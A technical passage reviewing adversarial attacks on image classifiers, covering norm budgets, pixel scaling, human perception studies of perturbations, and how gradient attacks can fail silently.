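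The step size also has to suit the norm. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used steps of 0.003 for an L∞ budget of 0.03, 0.05 for an L2 budget of 0.5, and 1 for an L1 budget of 12. An L2 attack with the L∞ step size of 0.003, starting from the clean image, would need at least 167 steps to reach the edge of the L2 ball.

### Budgets in different norms

Two chains of inequalities connect the norms:

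‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂

A perturbation's L2 norm equals its L∞ norm when only one value changes, and is √n times its L∞ norm when all n values change by the same amount. For a 32 × 32 colour image, √n is about 55.4, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value, or 127.5/255 to a single one.

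| Budget, on pixel values from 0 to 1 | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest change to one value | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 127.5/255 | 0.5 |
| L1 of 12 | 1.0/255 | 255/255 | 3.46 |

The L1 budget is the smallest of the three if the attacker spreads it evenly and the largest if the attacker concentrates it, so the three budgets have no fixed order of strength.

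The ranking of models by robustness can also change with the norm, so comparing them makes little sense without naming one. Maini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network against L∞ attacks and another against L2 attacks, and tested both on 1,000 images. Under L∞ attacks of size 0.03, the L∞-trained network kept about 50% accuracy and the L2-trained network 28%. Under L1 attacks of size 12, they kept 16% and 47%, respectively.

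Their MNIST results differ even more between the two norms. A network trained against L∞ attacks kept 90.3% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3, which allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 8.4. At an L2 budget of only 2, its accuracy was 13.6%. The L2 attacker could make much less total change, but could change individual pixels by far more than 0.3.

Some papers still compare L2 and L∞ budgets by their numerical values. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence with an L2 budget of 64/255 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, and describes the L2 attacker as weaker "at comparable nominal budgets". It attributes this to the L2 limit spreading the change and preventing large changes to single pixels. But this L2 budget lets one value change by 64/255, eight times the L∞ limit. A simpler explanation is that the L2 budget is tiny. Even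 on a 32 × 32 colour image, the L∞ ball includes perturbations whose L2 length is about seven times what the L2 budget allows.

Converting a budget from one norm to another can be useful if the conversion respects the inequalities between them. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, attacked networks that predict brain activity from 224 × 224 colour images. They paired an L∞ budget of 3/255 with an L2 budget of 5, since √150,528 × 3/255 is about 4.6. They found that the two budgets were also about equal in practice, presumably because steps along the sign of the gradient push most values to their limits. Results from the two attacks had a correlation of 0.97, although the ranking of the models differed slightly. The conversion works only from L∞ to L2, because an attacker with the same L2 budget could still put most of the perturbation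 into a few pixels.

### The same budget at another resolution

At 128 × 128, the input size that Tadessa and colleagues used, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 6.96, four times as much as at 32 × 32. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.6/255, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, compared with 2.3/255 at 32 × 32.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested how resolution affects the attack. They reduced the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained a separate network for each size. For each network, they looked for the smallest distortion at which an iterative gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the images. They report distortion as the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 length divided by n, so it can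 be compared across sizes.

One of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' networks identified vegetable seeds from JPEG-compressed photographs. The error that the attack needed fell from 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 pixels to 6.63 × 10⁻⁶ at 400, so the typical change per value fell from about 1.4/255 to 0.7/255. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as resolution rises. However, the L2 length of the perturbation rose from 0.60 to 1.78. The high-resolution network therefore looks more fragile under a limit on the typical change per value, but more robust under a limit on total L2 length.

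Other work on resolution fits this pattern. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) ran L∞ PGD with budgets up to 16/255 on pictures of dogs and churches at three sizes, and the networks were more vulnerable at the larger sizes. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many common networks, before training, the sum of the absolute slopes grows in proportion to √n. The predicted effect of an L∞ step is ε times this sum, so the same ε does more damage to a larger image. If the slopes are all of similar size, though, their Euclidean length hardly grows, so a fixed L2 budget does hardly any more damage to a larger image.

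A larger input often contains no extra information about a traffic sign. The smallest sign in LISA is 6 × 6 pixels. Enlarging it to 128 × 128 gives it about 455 times as many pixels as the camera recorded, and an attacker who works on the enlarged image can change each one separately.

### Pixel scales and normalised inputs

A budget also needs a pixel scale. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second.

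Many networks then normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s:

x′ = (x − m) / s

If m and s are both 0.5, normalisation maps values from 0 to 1 onto a range twice as wide, −1 to 1, so a stated ε is half as large on the 0-to-1 scale. An ε of 0.03 on the normalised values is 0.015 on the original scale, or 3.8/255, and a reader who took it for 7.65/255 would overestimate the perturbation limit by a factor of two. Multiplying ε by s converts L∞, L2 and L1 limits back to the 0-to-1 scale, while an L0 count stays the same. If s differs between red, green and blue, a single ε on the normalised scale gives each colour a different limit on the 0-to-1 scale.

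The limits for valid colours have to change too. If an attack works on values from −1 to 1 but clips them to 0 to 1, it turns everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey. This can change a value by half the pixel range whatever ε is, so the model's accuracy may collapse for reasons unrelated to the stated budget.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, avoid both problems by defining every budget on images with values from 0 to 1 and making normalisation part of the classifier, so the attack never handles normalised values directly. Not all papers are this clear. Tadessa and colleagues, for example, leave the scale of their ε uncertain.

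### Aimed changes and random noise

Two perturbations can have the same size in every norm and very different effects. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 or −0.01, and every input value moves by 8/255. Moving each value in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Choosing the directions at random typically changes the score by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017.

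The ratio between the two is √n, or about 55. To match the typical effect of the aimed perturbation, noise would have to move every value by about 443/255, which is more than the whole pixel range.

As a control, McNeal and Ratan Murty shuffled their adversarial perturbations to make noise of the same magnitude. The shuffled perturbations had little or no effect on the networks' predictions.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, work out how rarely noise would succeed in a simple case. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image and lies at an L2 distance d from it. If one draws a perturbation at random from an L2 ball of radius r, where r is at least d, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

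½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For a 30 × 30 colour image, n is 2,700. The chance is below 10⁻²⁴ if the ball's radius is five times the distance to the boundary, and about 6 in 10 million if the radius is ten times that distance.

They then tested real networks, including some trained on GTSRB. They picked six German signs that look clearly different and trained networks to tell two of them apart. For each correctly classified image, they computed a single gradient and tried 256 perturbations of increasing length in that direction, up to an L2 length of 5. They used the length of the shortest one that changed the label as a baseline. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations with lengths of up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the baseline, and counted the random perturbations as successful if any of the 2,000 changed the label.

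The table gives their results on test images. The noise columns count only images on which the gradient attack had succeeded.

| Signs | Success of gradient attack | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ | Noise at 2× | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h limit, end of no passing for heavy vehicles | 94.7% | 1.95 | 0.31 | 0% | 32.8% | 62.4% |
| End of no passing for heavy vehicles, keep right | 33.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 10.6% |
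| Keep right, turn right ahead | 66.1% | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| Turn right ahead, road work | 77.0% | 1.61 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 23.6% | 81.9% |
| Road work, general caution | 89.4% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 31.6% |

Noise of the same length as the gradient attack's perturbation never succeeded for four of the pairs and succeeded on 1.8% of images for the fifth. Testing with noise alone would have made these classifiers look very robust, although one gradient computation per image was enough to fool them on between a third and nearly all of the images.

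The longest noise, by contrast, succeeds surprisingly often. If every boundary were flat and lay where the gradient attack found it, 2,000 random draws at ten times that distance would include a success for at most about 0.1% of images. The actual shares run from 10.6% to 81.9%. The boundaries may curve towards the image, or there may be much closer boundary points that a single gradient direction missed. If the true distance were half the measured one, 2,000 draws would almost certainly include a success. The lengths in the table are therefore upper limits on the smallest adversarial perturbation, and PGD might well find shorter ones.

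Noise did worse on larger images, as the formula predicts. Sutton and colleagues ran the same test on two ImageNet networks, whose inputs have 150,528 values. The gradient attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images, but noise ten times as long succeeded on 2.5% and 1.4% of those images.

Training with noise didn't protect a network much either. For a network that classified CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes or cars, training with the strongest uniform noise reduced the gradient attack's success rate from 87% to 74%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 96% to 84%.

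### How concentrated an L1 attack needs to be

The German sign perturbations were uneven because an L2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient. For the first pair in the table, the average change was about 4/255, while the largest change averaged 79/255.

An L∞ budget smaller than such a peak change would also work. If the network behaved linearly, changing every value by about 21/255 in the direction of its gradient's sign would have the same effect. The large changes to a few values may be a by-product of the norm, and the attack might succeed without them.

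Shirian and colleagues tested this for L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on traffic signs. They fixed the L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped how far each value could move. To enforce both limits during the attack, they soft-thresholded the perturbation by λ, then clipped each entry to the cap and the valid pixel range. They chose λ so that the clipped result stayed within the L1 budget.

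Three L1 attacks were tested on six networks without adversarial training, for 18 combinations. In each combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any single value. With the tightest such cap for each combination, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate while its largest change shrank by 80%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

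The capped attack spreads its changes over more values than the uncapped one, even when both have the same L1 size. Shirian and colleagues gave the uncapped attack the L1 size that the capped one had used on each image, so that a smaller total change could not explain the difference. They also computed an effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which equals k when exactly k values change, all by the same amount. On the same ResNet-50, its median was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it, which is still only about 1% of the values in a 224 × 224 colour image.

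The cap has to apply during the search. When Shirian and colleagues let an attack finish on CIFAR-10 and only then clipped its largest changes to 16/255, its success rate was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the cap applied from the start. Another attack succeeded 3.8% of the time with clipping afterwards and 91.9% with the cap applied throughout. Clipping afterwards removes part of the perturbation when the search is already over, so the attack can't compensate elsewhere. An evaluator who tested a combined limit this way would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

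Results varied more for adversarially trained networks. For two networks trained against L∞ attacks, one of the L1 attacks fell below 95% of its original success under every cap tested. This makes sense because such training teaches a network to withstand small changes to many values, so an L1 attacker may need large changes to a few.

On one ImageNet network, an attack with an L1 budget succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. All the capped perturbations were also within the L1 budget, so the uncapped search missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images.

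## Whether a small perturbation is invisible, and whether that matters

Researchers usually justify a norm limit by appealing to human eyesight. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations with pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception, and half used them because other papers did. Written out, the usual argument has three premises:

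1. People do not notice a perturbation with a small norm.
2. A change that people do not notice leaves the true label unchanged.
3. An attacker needs to go unnoticed.

If all three hold, a norm ball contains the kind of change a real attacker would make. Nearly all experiments with human viewers test only whether people notice small perturbations.

### Large changes that people miss and small ones that they see

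Few people would notice if a 32 × 32 picture of a stop sign were shifted one pixel to the right, unless they flicked back and forth between the two pictures, but the shift is large in both the L∞ and L2 norms. Wherever a white letter now covers what was red, the green and blue values rise by perhaps 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the red value by perhaps 0.2. If this happens at 100 pixels, the L∞ norm of the change is about 230/255, roughly 29 times a budget of 8/255, and the L2 norm is about 13, roughly 26 times a budget of 0.5.

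If the sign instead stays where it was and its flat red area is given faint stripes, alternately 4/255 lighter and 4/255 darker, the L∞ norm of the perturbation is only 4/255. The stripes may well be visible on a large screen, though, because plain red has no texture to hide them.

Sen and colleagues found changes that people missed even though they exceeded the common L∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and changes within the limit that people noticed. In a photograph of a cat, they altered a rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels. The Inception v3 network misclassified the cat as a lynx once each value had moved by 20, but people didn't notice the change until 35. A test at ε = 8 would leave out every change in that range. In a photograph of a panda, people noticed FGSM noise at 4, half the limit.

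Each participant started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation step by step, and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. Each photograph could be perturbed in ten ways. Eight changed a chosen set of values by equal amounts, from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the image, and the other two followed FGSM and PGD perturbations. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

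If a measure matched human perception perfectly, every just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size by that measure. Sen and colleagues therefore took the median just-noticeable size for each type of change and divided the largest median by the smallest. This ratio would be 1 for a perfect measure. It was about 14 for the L∞ norm on all three photographs, and between 90 and 143 for the L2 norm.

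Changes to a single value account for much of this spread. They have a tiny L2 norm however strong they are, and about half the participants gave up on them without seeing anything. A comparison of two changes that both cover the whole picture is more relevant to PGD. On the macaw, people noticed PGD noise at a median L2 length of 1,049 on the 0–255 scale, or about 2 brightness levels per value. They noticed a smooth loss of contrast, in which every dark value became lighter and every bright value darker by the same amount, only at 4,402, which is about four times the L2 length and equals 8.5 levels per value.

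In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected ratings instead of thresholds. They altered twelve ImageNet photographs with six gradient attacks at five strengths each, producing 360 images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The table compares the results of the two studies and includes SSIM, a measure of image similarity explained below.

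| Measure | Largest just-noticeable size divided by smallest (Sen and colleagues) | Rank correlation with ratings (Fezza and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 14 to 14.3 | 0.645 |
| L2 | 90 to 143 | 0.958 |
| L1 | 46,460 to 499,559 | – |
| L0 | – | 0.915 |
| SSIM | 11,786 to 56,933 | 0.939 |

The two studies disagree most about L∞, which does much better than L2 or SSIM in the first and worst of all in the second. This is partly because Sen and colleagues capped most changes at 128 levels and excluded participants who gave up, which kept the L∞ ratio down. Fezza and colleagues used only attacks that alter many pixels, so none of their images had anything like a single changed value. Their attacks also varied widely in strength, with PGD budgets from 0.003 to 1.40, and almost any measure of total change can separate a faint perturbation from a severe one.

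Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage. Their data support this for L∞, but L2 ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did. L2 seems to predict fairly well which of two gradient perturbations looks worse, but to be a poor guide to whether people will notice an unfamiliar kind of change.

### What people notice at 8/255

Participants in both experiments could compare the altered image with the original. Two later studies mostly showed one image at a time and asked whether it had been altered, which is closer to how a person would come across an adversarial example.

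Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether 330 people could see perturbations in photographs of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. Each participant judged 50 images of ten birds, each shown unperturbed and at L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the perturbations at 1/255, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255.

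Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a very different result at the same budget. They were testing their own attack on large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, participants flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones. With a budget of 16, they flagged 42% and 2%.

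Some of the gap between 80% and 27% probably comes from the procedure. Redgrave and Czajka first showed people examples of clean and altered images, and then showed them each bird five times, which taught them what to look for. The attacks also differed, and a second test by Zhao and colleagues suggests the choice of attack matters a great deal. They gave ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. They told the participants that only half had been altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered.

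| Attack | Share of its images that people picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

These percentages have to average 50%, so they rank the attacks but don't give a detection rate for any of them. The ranking still shows that images with the same L∞ budget can look very different. Differences in L2 norm explain only some of this variation. SSA-CWA's perturbations had a slightly larger L2 norm than AnyAttack's, yet people picked far fewer of them.

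A perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 may or may not be visible. A claim that an attack's perturbations are imperceptible at 8/255 needs a test in which people view images from that attack, because results for another attack may be off by a factor of three.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Tests with people are slow and expensive, which makes a formula that predicts their answers attractive. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images within small windows, often 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. In each window it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure:

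SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] · [(2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)] · [(c + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two windows, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and c is the covariance between them. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is 1 when the windows are identical.

Unlike a norm, SSIM takes the background into account. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels is added to a uniform red area. With the usual constants, C₂ is about 58.5 and the contrast term is 58.5 / (16 + 58.5), so the window scores about 0.79. If the same noise is added to foliage whose values have a standard deviation of 40, the window scores about 0.995. This matches the experience that noise is easier to see on plain surfaces than on busy ones.

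SSIM works badly for other changes. Moving one-pixel-wide stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark within a window, so the structure term falls close to −1 although the pattern looks the same. Changing a single pixel hardly affects the average SSIM over a large photograph, however bright the pixel becomes. These failures help explain why SSIM did well on Fezza and colleagues' gradient noise and terribly on Sen and colleagues' more varied changes.

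Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network to compare images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Pass both images through the same convolutional network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel outputs to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate.
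4. Join all the outputs into one long vector φ(x) for each image. The distance is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

To check this distance against human judgement, the researchers showed people one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second image for a second, and asked whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, including attacks that bend or recolour the picture. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

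Average LPIPS distance, computed with an older network called AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack. LPIPS did better than L2 even with an untrained network. But the 0.94 correlation is between averages over groups of images, so LPIPS may be much less accurate for a single image.

A distance computed with a neural network also has that network's weaknesses. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler one, taken from the last hidden layer of Inception v3. On the macaw image, the just-noticeable distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. They had computed the PGD noise against Inception v3, so it changed the network's outputs a lot before people could see it. LPIPS uses several layers and may be harder to exploit, but an attacker who knows which network computes the distance can search for images where the distance doesn't match what people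 see.

Attacks with no norm limit depend even more on such substitutes, because their makers can't cite a small ε. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks, three that change colours and three that use image generators. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". None of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. GPT-4o, tested as a stand-in for the human raters, consistently detected only four of the six attacks.

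### Altered road signs

These experiments used photographs of animals, objects and everyday scenes, and their results may not carry over to traffic signs. Noise is easy to see on a sign's large flat areas, but harder to see when the picture is small, blurred or dark, as it often is. Visibility also depends on display size, since a 32 × 32 image that looks clean as a thumbnail can look speckled when it fills a screen.

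Descriptions of how visible perturbations are on traffic signs are mostly researchers' own impressions. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) altered German and Chinese sign images at 4, 8 and 16/255. They call the perturbations "barely visible" at 4/255 and "slightly visible" at 16/255, but they didn't test this on viewers. Their perturbations were also meant to spoil a classifier's training data, and every image of a class received the same pattern. PGD noise computed separately for each image could be more or less visible.

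The researchers' impressions suggest that perturbations are less visible than they were in the survey of bird images, where untrained people spotted most of them at 4/255. Either noise is harder to see on small sign images, or the researchers underestimated what a viewer would notice. Only a test with sign images could show which explanation is right.

In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 230 Americans with driving licences. They used two pictures of each of 11 signs and showed every picture in four versions: the original, one with PGD noise, one with a more visible attack designed for physical signs, and one with its pixels scrambled. For each of the 88 images, participants rated how strongly they agreed that it showed, for example, a stop sign, and that current AI would classify it as one.

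Participants rated AI as less capable than themselves, but they overestimated how well it would do on the attacked images. An earlier study by the same group found a similar overestimate for a stop sign with a visible physical attack. Garcia and colleagues describe the PGD images as almost identical to the originals, but this is their own judgment. The ratings concern what the sign was and what a computer would take it to be, so they can't be converted into a visibility threshold.

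If a car relies on its driver to take over when it misreads a sign, the driver has to expect that mistake. A driver who easily reads an altered sign may assume that the car has classified it correctly too, whether or not the noise is visible.

### Unnoticed changes and unchanged labels

The true label of a sign image is the one a competent person would give it. People who can't tell the altered image from the original will normally give both the same label, so the second premise is nearly true by definition.

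The rule that an unnoticeable change preserves a sign's meaning can't hold without exception, though. If we faded a picture of a 30 km/h sign into one of an 80 km/h sign through a thousand intermediate pictures, nobody could tell any picture from the next, yet the label would change somewhere along the way. Pictures close to that point have no secure label to preserve, but a clear picture of either sign is far enough away that an unnoticed change won't alter its meaning.

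A small norm doesn't guarantee that an image's correct label stays the same either, and this is the more practical danger. Hapuarachchi and colleagues note that some sign images are very dark. Suppose the digits in one of them are only 16 brightness levels darker than their background. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase the number by raising the digits 8 levels and lowering the background 8. If the model then gives the wrong speed limit, the evaluator will count an error on an image that no person could read. At 16/255, the same can happen to digits within 32 levels of their background. Robust accuracy at the larger budgets may therefore partly reflect bad photographs, and an evaluator can check this by asking people to label a sample of the attacked images.

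People can notice a change to an image and still be sure of its label. Graffiti on a stop sign is easy to see, but the sign still means stop. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish between two sets of adversarial examples. One contains only changes that people can't perceive. The other contains every image that people label one way and the classifier another, including signs with obvious patches on them.

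In the broader sense, an adversarial example only has to keep its true label, so the 80% detection rate for birds at 8/255 doesn't invalidate a test at that limit. Redgrave and Czajka apply a stricter standard. They suggest that such perturbations may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks, and argue that weaker ones are more dangerous because nobody catches them. Their argument is a good one when a person checks the system's inputs. But if a car acts on a sign before anyone has looked at the camera image, misreading the sign is just as serious when the noise is obvious.

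### Whether an attacker has to hide

Sen and colleagues cite two works, including Gilmer and colleagues' *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), for the criticism that the usual assumption oversimplifies the threat. The objection is easy to make for road signs, because drivers pass signs with stickers, dirt, rust and bullet holes every day and think nothing of it. An attacker's sign only has to look innocuous enough that nobody suspects an attack. Passers-by also have no clean copy of the sign to compare it with, unlike the participants in most visibility experiments. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs were clearly visible but resembled ordinary vandalism.

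It is also hard to think of a road attacker for whom a norm ball describes what they can do. Someone at the roadside can change part of a sign by a large amount but can't adjust every pixel of the camera image by up to 8/255. Someone who has broken into the car's computer could, but would have no reason to stop at 8/255, since no person looks at those images. Anyone who only wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down.

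Attackers in some other settings do have to hide their changes. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who breaks into a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a classifier counts the bubble as filled. Suppose the candidates stand at 50% and 48%, with 2% of ballots blank. Under the paper's model, the attacker would need to alter about 3,850 of every 100,000 ballots to tie the race, if every altered bubble works and officials discard ballots with two marks. Voters would look closely at those ballots, and a few complaints could expose the scheme.

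Kamal and colleagues set a separate limit for each norm by showing printed examples to six election security experts, who chose an acceptable level for each attack by majority vote. For greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels, the panel accepted an L∞ limit of 16/255, an L2 limit of 2, an L1 limit of 20 and an L0 limit of one pixel. The levels they could choose from were far apart, especially for L0, where the next option after one pixel was ten. The one-pixel L0 attack was nearly harmless, but a limit of five or six pixels might have been just as hard to see and more effective.

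The team then printed and scanned 1,000 bubbles for each attack and network, half blank and half filled. The table compares accuracy on the digital images with accuracy after printing, for three of the norms at the panel's limits.

| Network | L∞, digital | L∞, printed | L2, digital | L2, printed | L1, digital | L1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (a linear classifier) | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
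| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

This attacker can succeed even when a network's accuracy is still 50%, because the attacks often made a network read every blank bubble as filled while it still read the filled ones correctly.

The L∞ perturbations succeeded against VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on every digital image but on none of the printed ones. The scans passed through a denoising network before classification, which may have removed part of the perturbation. On CaiT, printing made hardly any difference. The panel's limits therefore measure how much noise an attacker could hide, but not how much of its effect would remain after printing and scanning.

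### The norm ball as a test

Norm limits can be defended even if the perturbations are visible and no realistic attacker would use them. If every colour value in a clear picture of a stop sign changes by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range, the picture still shows a stop sign, and a reliable classifier should still classify it as one. A classifier that doesn't is faulty, whether or not anyone exploits it, because its output depends on details irrelevant to the sign's meaning.

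Such a test is also exact and repeatable. Two laboratories can check whether a perturbation lies within 8/255 by subtracting the original image from the perturbed one, and projection under L∞ takes a single clipping operation. When Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of PGD with an LPIPS limit, they had to approximate both the best step and the projection, and the limit changed with the network used to compute the distance. Detection rates of 27% and 80% at the same budget suggest that a limit defined by human viewers would be even harder to reproduce.

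The test is informative mainly when a model fails it. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) make this point about their collection of norm-limited adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They treat a failure as strong evidence that a detector isn't robust, but a good score as inconclusive, because an attack aimed at that particular detector might still succeed. Similarly, a sign classifier that survives PGD may not be robust, because the search may have missed a perturbation that would fool it.

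A classifier's failure under this attack has little bearing on ordinary driving. In Sutton and colleagues' tests on German signs, random noise of the same norm as the gradient perturbation almost never changed the label, so rain or a poor camera is unlikely to cause the same error. The failure does show that harmful inputs exist close to a normal image, but how often a car will meet one depends on whether somebody can put it in front of the camera.

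Robustness within one norm limit also gives little protection against other changes that are equally hard to see. Laidlaw and colleagues set the strengths of several attacks on ImageNet photographs so that people noticed them about equally often. A network trained against L∞ perturbations was 55.7% accurate under the L∞ attack, but only 3.7% accurate under an L2 attack and 4.6% under an attack that slightly bends the picture.

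## How a gradient attack can fail without showing it

A successful PGD attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the norm limit, but a failed attack may have missed one. An attack is reliable on a given model if its failure is good evidence that no adversarial example exists within that limit.

Suppose a model classifies a share A of clean images correctly, and a share R would withstand every perturbation in the ball. If the attack succeeds on a share h of the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example, the measured robust accuracy is

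R + (1 − h)(A − R)

If a classifier has 95% accuracy on clean images and a true robust accuracy of 40%, an attack that succeeds on 98% of the correctly classified images that can be fooled within the norm limit gives a measured robust accuracy of 41.1%. An attack that succeeds on half of them gives 67.5%, and one that never succeeds gives 95%. The measured figure can't fall below the true robust accuracy. A defence can raise the measured figure by raising the true robust accuracy or by making the attack succeed less often, but the second doesn't make the model more robust.

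The value of h depends on the model as well as the attack. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, PGD nearly matched the best known attacks under the L∞ norm but found hardly any adversarial examples under L2.

A successful attack normally shows that the perturbation fooled the model, but it may not if the model's outputs are random. If such a model mislabels an unaltered image 10% of the time, 20 tries have an 88% chance of producing at least one error without any attack.

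### Causes of silent failure

Some failures come from the settings, such as too few steps or a step size that is too large. The code can also cause a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that find an adversarial example but return a later image that the model classifies correctly.

Other failures come from gradient masking in the model, which can be deliberate or accidental.

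If a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before its first layer, a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. But with a budget of 8/255, an attacker can still push about half of all pixel values across a rounding threshold, and each of those rounded values then changes by 32 levels, four times the budget. The usual remedy is to keep the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient.

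Some defences resize the image by a random amount or add noise before classifying it, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1 and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient from a single run then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients at each step raises this to 84%.

Rounding can leave a very confident model without a usable gradient. The table shows the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores (p − 1 for the true class, p for the others), computed in 32-bit arithmetic. The model has three classes, and the first is the true one. Only the scale of the scores changes from row to row.

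| Scores | Probability of true class | Derivative, true class | Derivative, second class | Derivative, third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 1 after rounding | 0 after rounding | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 220, 110, 0 | 1 after rounding | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding |

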